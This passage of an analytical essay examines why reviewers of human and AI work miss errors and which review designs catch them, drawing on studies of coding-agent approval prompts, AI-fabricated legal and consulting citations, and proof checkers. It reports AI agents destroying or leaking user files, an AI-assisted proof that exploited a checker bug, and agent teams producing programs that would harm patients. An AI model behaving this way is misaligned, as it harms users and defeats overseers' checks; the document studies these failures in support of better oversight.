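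The nurses had practical reasons. They were short of time and colleagues, and people constantly interrupted them. Many also thought the check was pointless for a familiar medicine and a familiar patient. A nurse who had given the same dose for three shifts said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is a reasonable argument about the prescription, but someone has to measure the dose into a syringe again each time and could pick up the wrong bottle.

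The rules also gave nurses little reason to take them seriously. On one ward, a single nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler, but adding a plastic spacer required a second check. A nurse responsible for medication safety said that managers had refused outright when asked whether they wanted to drop the double check for oral medicines, although no law required it. Sutherland and colleagues concluded that the checks were "performative at best" and seemed to serve the organisation's need for control more than any concern of the nurses.

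One hospital had introduced barcode scanning to enforce the checks. The laptops were often in use elsewhere, printers failed, and spilled liquid medicine made labels unreadable. Nurses overrode the scanner and signed by hand to avoid delaying treatment. A pharmacy manager thought the hospital should drop the system if it wasn't working, but said some ward managers liked having its data.

A nurse on the next shift who sees two signatures can't tell whether the second person recalculated the dose or only glanced at the bottle. Some of the effective reviewers on the wards were not the official ones. In one case, doctors failed for three days to realise that a medicine was causing a child's symptoms, until a pharmacist came to the ward and told them. The pharmacist knew things the doctors didn't, and had not spent three days working from their explanation.

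### Approval prompts for AI agents

AI coding agents write programs, run commands and change files on their users' computers. Many stop to ask permission before they act, which makes the user a reviewer dozens or hundreds of times a day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. In most of them, an agent had destroyed, overwritten or leaked files, or someone had demonstrated an attack that would make it do so. The other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

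Zhong and colleagues judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched the prompts off, a setting that users call "YOLO mode", so nobody reviewed the harmful action. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports had both problems. The researchers think users switch the prompts off because there are so many, since a user who leaves them on may have to answer hundreds in one session.

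The uninformative prompts put users in the same position as the critic in the contract example, who had the summary but not the contract. A prompt shows the agent's proposed command, but not what the command will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, and the user can't find out what that code is by reading the prompt more carefully.

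People tend to post about disasters, so these reports can't show how often users refused a harmful command. User review was also the least common of the three kinds of cause. Weak safeguards in the agents' software played a part in 218 reports, and mistakes by the model in 168.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

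But people read some requests more carefully than others. Three quarters said they looked harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention. It should catch an agent that openly asks to delete a drive, as one interviewee's agent did, but it works less well when a harmful action looks routine.

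Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its prompts. On its own, this is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the prompts may be for harmless actions. In Yan's experiment, the researcher knew which actions went beyond what the agent had been asked to do, and every group approved at least 40% of the ones it was prompted about.

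### Careful about code, less careful about actions

A developer can review an agent's finished code and still pay little attention to what the agent did while writing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both in August and September 2026. They asked how often, without close review, developers approved seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords and other secrets.

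| Developers | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no such knowledge or concern | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. The other difference was significant, but in the opposite direction from what one would hope. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Developers who use agents heavily may hear about more incidents and also tire of seeing more prompts. But the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavy use may not fully explain it.

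Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without careful checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may also be more inclined to use diffs.

The developers described their own habits, and the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey site. Still, the results suggest a risk for whoever approves the code next. An agent could read a password file while writing a correct program, and the program might show no sign of it. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

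### Suspicion of AI-written code

Most developers in one survey said they were warier of code changes written by AI than of those written by people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human and AI pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that a colleague reviews before they go in. Of these reviewers, 65% said they started with less trust in the AI's changes, 24% with the same trust and 11% with more.

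| Reviewers' answers | Changes written by people | Changes written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 53% | 16% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 29% | 55% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19% | 44% |

People say they review AI-written code more strictly than other code and rely less on other people's assurances. One reviewer wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." If people behave as they say, these reports are the clearest evidence in the field against a general tendency to trust AI too much.

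Records of what reviewers do are less reassuring. Salerno and colleagues cite a study which found that projects merged changes co-written by AI faster than changes written only by humans, with fewer comments and reviews. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite research in which many changes submitted by agents received no human review, but also a study in which AI-written code went through more rounds of review than human-written code. These findings could all be true if projects merge simple changes quickly and argue over difficult ones.

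Suspicion also doesn't ensure that reviewers find the errors. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which the survey also cites, 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI had no reliable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Of the 158 surveyed reviewers who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't.

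### When polished writing stopped signalling good research

Readers with little time use careful writing as a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether that sign is still reliable in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), using 2.1 million research papers posted online between January 2018 and June 2024. They estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had helped to write it. They also measured how complex the writing was, using sentence and word length, and checked whether papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

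More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a major machine learning conference in 2024. They also found it when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research, but their data support a slightly different conclusion. They measured quality by the decisions of human reviewers, so if the language had fooled those reviewers, the more complex papers would have done better. The reviewers seem to have recognized the weak research, or perhaps they disliked writing that sounded like AI. A reader who has only the polished paper, without a reviewer's opinion, is more likely to be misled, because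 complex language used to be a sign of good research and is now a sign of weak research.

The study can't show that using AI caused the reversal, and its method misses authors who heavily edit what a model writes. Its data also end before reasoning models arrived, and today's models write much better.

### Fabricated citations in Lacey v. State Farm

The next three cases became public because review failed or allegedly failed. They can show how an error gets past several people, but not how often that happens, because reporters rarely cover an invented citation that a junior lawyer removed from a brief, and nobody can count the ones that remain undiscovered.

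Lawyers from two firms represented the plaintiff in Lacey v. State Farm, an insurance dispute in California. According to the federal court's sanctions order (C.D. Cal., 2025), a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief, and the outline contained false legal research. The lawyer sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who put the material into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing the brief.

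The next reader was Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle part of the case. Today's General Counsel's *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (2025) reports that 9 of the brief's 27 citations were flawed and that at least two cited cases did not exist. Wilner at first believed the citations were real and "almost" put them into an order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). He then noticed that some could not be verified.

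After learning of problems with their citations, the lawyers filed a corrected brief that still contained several invented ones. The corrected brief was in one way more misleading than the original, because its readers knew the lawyers had been warned and would expect them to have looked up every citation, not just followed normal practice.

Each handover had made the research look better supported. K&L Gates received it as a colleague's outline and the court received it as a brief from two law firms, but still nobody had looked up the cases. The first person to search for them found the problem, which took no special insight.

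Wilner struck out the brief, barred further requests for evidence on the issue it addressed, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. The ABA Journal reports that Wilner called the affair "a collective debacle" and did not sanction any individual lawyer. In the Berlin experiments on shared monitoring, people checked less when nobody would know who had checked. Because the penalty fell only on the firms, it is up to them to give each lawyer a reason to check.

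### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to examine a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes the work as an "independent assurance review", so the report was itself meant to be a check others could rely on. The department published it on 4 July 2025.

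Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, then read the report and found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to colleagues, according to Accounting Times. One example was a book on welfare law that the report cited as the work of Lisa Burton Crawford, according to a journalist's enquiry in correspondence that the department (DEWR) released. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

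The Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August. The finance department raised it with Deloitte three days later, according to the department's letter to the firm. Deloitte eventually corrected the report. The new version disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned, according to BusinessNow. In October, Deloitte sent the department a letter of apology (2025) and refunded more than A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's original value, according to CFO Dive.

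Any checks that Deloitte and the department carried out failed to remove the invented sources before publication. Readers of the July version could take reassurance from a large firm's name, the word "assurance", a government department's decision to publish, and footnotes, which usually indicate that an author has consulted sources. Rudge did not need these signals, because specialists know what others in their field have written. Someone outside the field could have discovered that the cited books did not exist by searching for them, but had much less reason to search.

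The report's findings about the welfare system may still be correct despite the false references. But nobody can rely on the footnotes as evidence for those findings without checking each one, which is the work the department had paid to avoid.

### Bulk sign-off at Cigna

The third case involves simpler software, and what the reviewers were supposed to do is disputed. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at Cigna, a large US health insurer. The software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. It put the mismatches into batches, and a company doctor signed the refusals.

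According to internal documents in the report, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Former employees said doctors signed without opening the patients' files. When a refusal was wrong, the doctor's signature was a false acceptance of the software's decision.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said nobody lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients sued the company in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue.

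Cigna's reply helps explain the short review times, because a doctor may need only a second to confirm that a code is not on a list, especially if the software has already checked. But in that case the doctor's signature adds almost nothing to the software's decision. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so a patient who learns that a doctor made the decision will expect the doctor to have used medical judgement about their own case. The disagreement is therefore partly about accuracy and partly about whether a doctor's signature should mean that the doctor has judged the individual case.

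### Ceremonial checking

Organisation theory offers an explanation for such cases that does not depend on laziness or misplaced trust. Everyone involved may understand how little the check does. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders regard them as signs of a properly run organisation. When a procedure fits badly with the daily work, the organisation often keeps it but lets people work in their own way, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

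Close inspection would expose the gap between an organisation's formal procedures and its actual work. Organisations therefore tend to make inspection ceremonial. People confirm that the procedure took place, avoid looking hard at its results, and rely on one another's good faith for the rest. Even a ceremonial check can confer legitimacy.

This theory fits the children's wards better than automation bias or social loafing does. The nurses knew what a primed check was and did not believe that a colleague had carefully verified the dose. Some thought the requirement existed for the organisation's benefit. The theory also explains why managers might defend a check that the people doing it consider useless, since outsiders would notice if it were removed but not if it were done badly.

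However, managers can have good reasons for keeping a check that usually finds nothing. Sutherland and colleagues did not measure errors, and a second nurse who catches one dangerous dose a year may be worth having. To call a check ceremonial with confidence, we would need to know that it misses most errors and that the organisation avoids finding this out. The ward studies provide some evidence that checks miss most errors, but only hints that hospitals avoid finding this out.

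### Green's argument about human oversight

Governments that worry about letting an algorithm decide who gets a benefit or stays in jail often require a person to oversee it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world that take this approach. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement.

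Green first argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require. He cites the research on automation bias and a study of the London police, who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. People can also make mistakes when they overrule an algorithm. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

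Green then argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe to use. The main example is State v. Loomis, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about the program's errors and biases, but it allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

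Green replies that if scores may only accompany sentences that judges would have given anyway, they serve no purpose. If they do change sentences, he argues, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the original worries about the program. This dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a second opinion can be useful if it changes a few difficult decisions, even if it makes no difference to most. But Green is right that the court offered no evidence that judges can recognise when a score is wrong.

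Some official guidance treats frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful oversight. Staff may be overriding correct decisions, so this repeats the mistake of judging a reviewer by the share of drafts they approve.

Green also argues that oversight shifts blame. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics pointed out its limits, it described the output as a "second opinion" for staff to review. The agency can take credit for adopting the system if it works, while responsibility for failures falls on the employee who made the final decision, who usually had no say in the algorithm's design. Green thinks this would be a problem even if employees were good at catching errors. Blame doesn't always fall on individuals, though, since in the Lacey case the firms paid and the individual lawyers did not.

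### The case for human review

The best reply to Green is that an agency might use the same algorithm even without a human reviewer. In that case, a weak reviewer who catches some errors is still an improvement, unless the reviewer adds more errors than they remove or leads others to stop checking. Green's argument is strongest where the promise of oversight persuades a court or legislature to allow the algorithm at all. The Loomis ruling is a plausible example. In other cases, officials who cite human oversight to defend an algorithm may only be justifying a decision they had already made for other reasons.

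There is also good evidence that front-line staff can catch an algorithm's errors in practice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores calls to a child abuse hotline to help staff decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. In a 2020 evaluation that Green acknowledges, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

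The hotline staff had spoken to the caller and could compare the caller's story with the score. The lawyers who received the AI-written outline never looked for information about the case from another source. The study doesn't show that the hotline staff caught every error, or that staff elsewhere would do as well.

Human review has purposes besides finding errors. A person can consider circumstances that an algorithm's designers did not foresee, and can listen to an objection from the person affected. Green accepts that some decisions need this kind of human judgement, but wants agencies to show that their reviewers improve decisions before adopting an algorithm. Most of the policies in the survey assume that they do.

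## Designs for review that finds errors, and how they tested

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could recognise some wrong scores because they had spoken to the caller. An organisation can give its reviewers a similar advantage by providing something other than the draft to check it against. Other designs are meant to keep reviewers from copying each other or approving without thinking. All of these designs take extra work, and most can become a formality.

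### Specifications written beforehand

A specification describes what a program should do. If it includes examples that a computer can run, the computer can test any version of the program against them. One example might be that a list of 10 items, shown 5 to a page, has items 6 to 10 on its second page. The result depends only on what the program does, so tidier code or a confident explanation can't change it.

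Zietsman (2026) compared this method with AI reviewers that saw only the code. Each of three small experiments used five short functions with one planted bug apiece, and each reviewer examined every function five times. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as an error in the rule for leap years, Claude and the examples both caught every bug in every run.

The second experiment used five bugs that each broke a convention of a specialised field. Claude found three of them in every run, a fourth in four of the five runs, and the fifth in none. The fifth bug was in a function that estimated interest rates by drawing a straight line between known values, whereas bond markets use a logarithmic method. Each time, Claude raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

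The third experiment used four AI reviewers and five more bugs of this kind. The table shows how many times each reviewer found the bug without help in its five runs.

| What the function handled | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
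| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The runnable examples caught all five bugs. One bug swapped the fuel reserve rules for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude asserted in every run that the swapped rules were correct. Using reviewers from several companies helped with that bug because Gemini got the rule right, but it didn't help with the diagnosis codes.

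The comparison heavily favours the examples, because Zietsman knew where the bugs were and aimed the examples at them. Someone who writes a specification before the code exists will overlook some cases. The experiments therefore show that a specification works when it covers the right case, but not how often it would cover that case.

A specification can also help an AI reviewer. In a first attempt at the second experiment, the functions came with descriptions that happened to mention the conventions, and Claude checked the code against them. Zietsman had to remove them to test review without a specification.

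The main drawback is the work of deciding in advance what the program should do. AI can reduce the amount people have to write. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which a model drafted examples in under five minutes, and staff reported often saving a full day's work per feature. But people still have to check that the examples describe what they want. If they approve the examples without reading them, the specification may contain the same misunderstanding as the code, and every test will pass.

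### Running code and looking up sources

Reviewers who have no specification can still run the program or open the sources. Three test runs refuted the supposed OpenSSL flaw that more than 80 agents had endorsed. Software can do some of this checking. The court assistant, for example, discarded quotations that were not in the case file, although a real quotation may still fail to support the claim attached to it.

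A reviewer catches more errors when it looks up more of the draft. In one part of the experiment with financial briefs, Lijo limited how many source lines the AI reviewer could open, using 25 flawed briefs for each limit. The reviewer caught none of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every figure. Its single lookup did better than a random one, which would have exposed about 15% of the errors. But a reviewer that had opened one source line could truthfully report that it had consulted the filings and still have missed about two thirds of the errors.

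These checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. The test software that Farrag examined loaded each program but never ran its tests, so every program passed. Planting a fault and checking whether the tests failed would have exposed this in minutes.

### Proof checkers

The strictest external check comes from mathematics. Lean is a language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a program called a kernel can verify every step. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules, so the rewording that persuaded AI reviewers of scientific papers would have no effect on it.

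On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to review by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, based on four checks.

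| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had already vetted the statement, which is in Lean's standard mathematics library, Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with the one in Mathlib |
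| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it |

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and would reject only a supposed proof of it.

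A misstated theorem that happens to be true is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof. A proof can also establish less than readers assume. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code was only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have thought so.

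The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in a library that experts had checked. Some other theorems need thousands of lines of definitions. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, depends on about 5,600 such lines, and Xena's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

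The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The invalid proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug.

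A system searching for anything the checkers will accept can find the gaps in both, whereas it would have been an extraordinary coincidence for both to fail at random. Revising a text until a reviewer approves it carries the same danger, although here the developers could fix the gap permanently, and did so an hour after receiving a bug report.

By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which has a mathematical proof that its checking method can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Bugs in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so the developers made a second version in another programming language. The communities used both on the Riemann proof.

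This kind of checking takes little effort compared with reading millions of lines, but it can require a lot of computing power. Xena's writer ran out of memory trying to compile an earlier 13-million-line proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. A larger limitation is that few documents resemble proofs. A computer could compare a date in the contract summary with the date in a clause, but nobody has a formal definition of a summary that omits nothing important.

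### Hiding the earlier verdict

When no outside reference is available, a second opinion is more useful if the first one hasn't influenced it. The simplest way to ensure this is to withhold the first reviewer's verdict until the second has recorded theirs. In the Berlin experiments with chemical batches, this also kept second checkers from reducing their effort.

Telling reviewers to ignore information seems to be a poor substitute for withholding it, at least for AI models. Lijo cites two studies from 2026. In one, AI judges warned to disregard earlier scores still gave scores close to them. In the other, AI code reviewers missed faults when the code came with misleading information. Removing the information restored their ability to find the faults, but a warning did not.

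Hiding the first reviewer's verdict takes more time because the second reviewer has to start from the beginning, which gives busy people a reason to skip it. The nurses in the Australian children's hospital rarely checked independently. Software can make this step harder to skip by locking the first verdict, but the two reviewers can still talk to each other.

### Giving an AI report to only one reviewer

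An AI report on a paper might help a scientific journal's human reviewers but also make their reviews more alike. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, analyses this problem. The editor already has the AI report, so human reviewers are useful for what they add to it. If two reviewers both read the report, they may investigate the same issues and miss the same flaws. Gans argues that giving it to only one of them can provide the editor with one review that benefits from the report and one that is independent of it.

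A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose two reviewers without an AI report each find 40% of a paper's flaws, independently of each other. The AI report identifies half of the flaws. A reviewer who reads it repeats all of those but relaxes, and finds only 10% of the other flaws.

| Who reads the AI report | Flaws the two reviewers find together |
|---|---|
| Both | 60% |
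| Neither | 64% |
| One | 73% |

If reading the report didn't reduce reviewers' effort, they would find 82% of the flaws whether one or both of them read it. In this example, giving the report to the second reviewer too never helps, and it does harm if that reviewer puts in less effort as a result.

An editor could also reach 82% by having both reviewers work without the report and then reading it separately. But Gans points out that reviewers who know which issues the report will cover may not check those issues themselves. The example also leaves out a benefit of sharing the report with one reviewer, which is that it may lead that reviewer to investigate something more deeply.

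How well these policies work depends largely on whether reviewers follow them. Some reviewers already consult AI tools privately, and if those tools make similar mistakes, the reviews aren't independent. Even giving everyone an official report could then help by replacing some of the private use. Enforcing any of these policies would require monitoring, and the journal would have to protect reviewers' identities.

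Gans proposes that journals randomly vary who gets the report and compare how much the reviewers disagree. This is practical because it doesn't require knowing how good each paper is. But reviewers can disagree because they noticed different real flaws or because one of them was careless, so a journal would also need some papers with known errors to tell whether the reviews had improved.

### Questions that make people think first

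Another approach makes readers think about their decision before they can approve, for example by asking them to justify it or by delaying the AI's recommendation. Such steps are called cognitive forcing functions, and medicine and aviation used them first. The main early test with AI advice was a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) summarise it as finding that the steps reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

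Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of question on 214 people reviewing AI-assisted writing. In each of five tasks, participants saw an AI's plan and the resulting draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

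People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who answered questions about what might change accepted the most, a statistically significant difference. In the raw results, neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Answering both kinds of question didn't help significantly either.

The adjusted analysis conflicts with the raw results. After accounting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers report that considering assumptions lowered the odds of an accurate judgement by 55% compared with no question. But the group asked about assumptions had the highest raw accuracy. People also did better on the tasks with planted errors in the adjusted results, but worse in the raw results. One possible explanation is that the analysis counted inaccurate answers as accurate and vice versa. If so, the assumptions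 question helped considerably, but it's hard to know without a correction or a repeat of the study.

Participants rated the less effective question as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two questions by asking its staff would probably have picked the worse one. Neither question had right or wrong answers, and people could answer the assumptions question by picking from a list. This kept the effort low, but it would also let a tired reviewer click through without thinking.

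A required checkpoint can become less effective in the same way. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and requires their approval at each stage before continuing. Even with these checkpoints, 35% of 63 users reported high trust in its summaries without additional human checking after using it for about 15 minutes. People who expected to save more time tended to report more trust. The survey didn't record whether anyone had approved an error, and it had no comparison group, so the checkpoints may not have caused the trust.

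### Naming someone responsible

A team can have many reviewers and still have nobody who checks the finished product. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted because, of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

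Single agents tended to put catching sepsis first, while teams often gave it less weight. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving every programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either.

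Naming one programmer as safety lead worked much better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file, whoever had written it. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. These are the estimated gains over an ordinary team across all five models:

| Arrangement | Increase in the share of sepsis cases caught |
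|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | 15 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

To find out why, the researchers had another model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit, but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work. An agent that looks only at its own part may never notice that the program would harm patients, and an agent that does notice may decide that fixing the program is someone else's job.

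The score in this experiment doesn't measure accuracy. A program that treated every patient would catch all the sepsis cases, at $4,000 each. The safety lead made the teams more cautious, but not necessarily better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

The lead alone was also less reliable than the average suggests, since results were uneven for two of the five models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the lead and the document each helped inconsistently on their own, but together they brought most models within a few points of a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

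The result fits the Berlin finding that people who expected individual feedback did not reduce their effort. But a lead needs time and the authority to make changes, and an organisation can easily name one without providing either. Among human reviewers, naming a lead might also give everyone else a reason to stop looking for errors.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers by planting known errors in some drafts and recording how many get through. It should include correct drafts too, to measure false rejections. If reviewers can change the text, the organisation also has to count the errors they fix and the errors they introduce. It has to remove the planted errors before anyone uses the drafts.

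A perfect result is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a reviewer catches all 30 planted errors. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors would still do this with a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The usual 95% standard of confidence therefore rules out only miss rates above about 10%. After n planted errors and no misses, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

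which is roughly 3/n. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of errors takes about 300 planted errors without a miss. If the reviewer misses one of 30, the limit rises from about 10% to about 15%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, using correct drafts instead of flawed ones.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Lijo cites research suggesting that tests with planted errors can overstate how many real errors a reviewer would detect. In Lijo's experiment, some errors replaced a figure with another company's, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. The reviewers in Litvak's test all missed some omissions, so a set of planted errors without omissions would have made them look better.

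Real errors are also usually rarer than planted ones. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it seldom appears, so a test in which a third of the drafts are flawed may overstate the share of errors caught by a reviewer whose ordinary work contains one error in a hundred drafts. Mixing a few planted errors into normal work avoids this, but collecting 300 of them then takes much longer.

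### An audit rule for skipping review

Measurement can also show that a review stage is unnecessary. To decide whether to stop reviewing a certain kind of draft, Lijo proposes first choosing q, the error rate below which skipping review would be acceptable. Review stops only if a thorough audit of about 3/q drafts finds no errors in any of them. This rule applies the same formula to the writer's errors instead of the reviewer's misses.

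The rule requires 352 clean drafts for the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's worked example and about 67 for the 4.5% threshold in the experiment. The model that wrote the financial briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, so its error rate was probably below 2.1%. An AI reviewer checked every figure in 20 of these briefs and found nothing to correct. Writing and reviewing the briefs this way cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write them without review, and took 3.2 times as long.

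The rule certifies only one kind of task, and a company that audits many kinds and picks those with the best results will overestimate their reliability. In Lijo's example, a model succeeds 80% of the time on every kind of task. If a company audits ten drafts of each kind and calls a kind reliable when at least nine are correct, about 38% of the kinds will qualify, and their success rate will appear to be 93%. Testing the selected kinds again on new drafts would reveal the true rate of 80%.

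### What an approval notice should contain

A reader who sees only "approved" has to guess what the reviewer did. The statement on the Riemann hypothesis listed each check and how people had carried it out, so readers had much less to guess. While the checks were still running, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gave a table of results with times and log files. It also named the two checks that hadn't finished, so readers could see that the results were incomplete.

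Ordinary documents could carry a shorter version. For the contract summary, an honest notice might look like this:

| Item | What the reviewer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All dates in the summary | Compared each with the signed contract | Corrected the cancellation deadline from 31 May to 31 March |
| Payment amounts | Compared each with the signed contract | No errors found |
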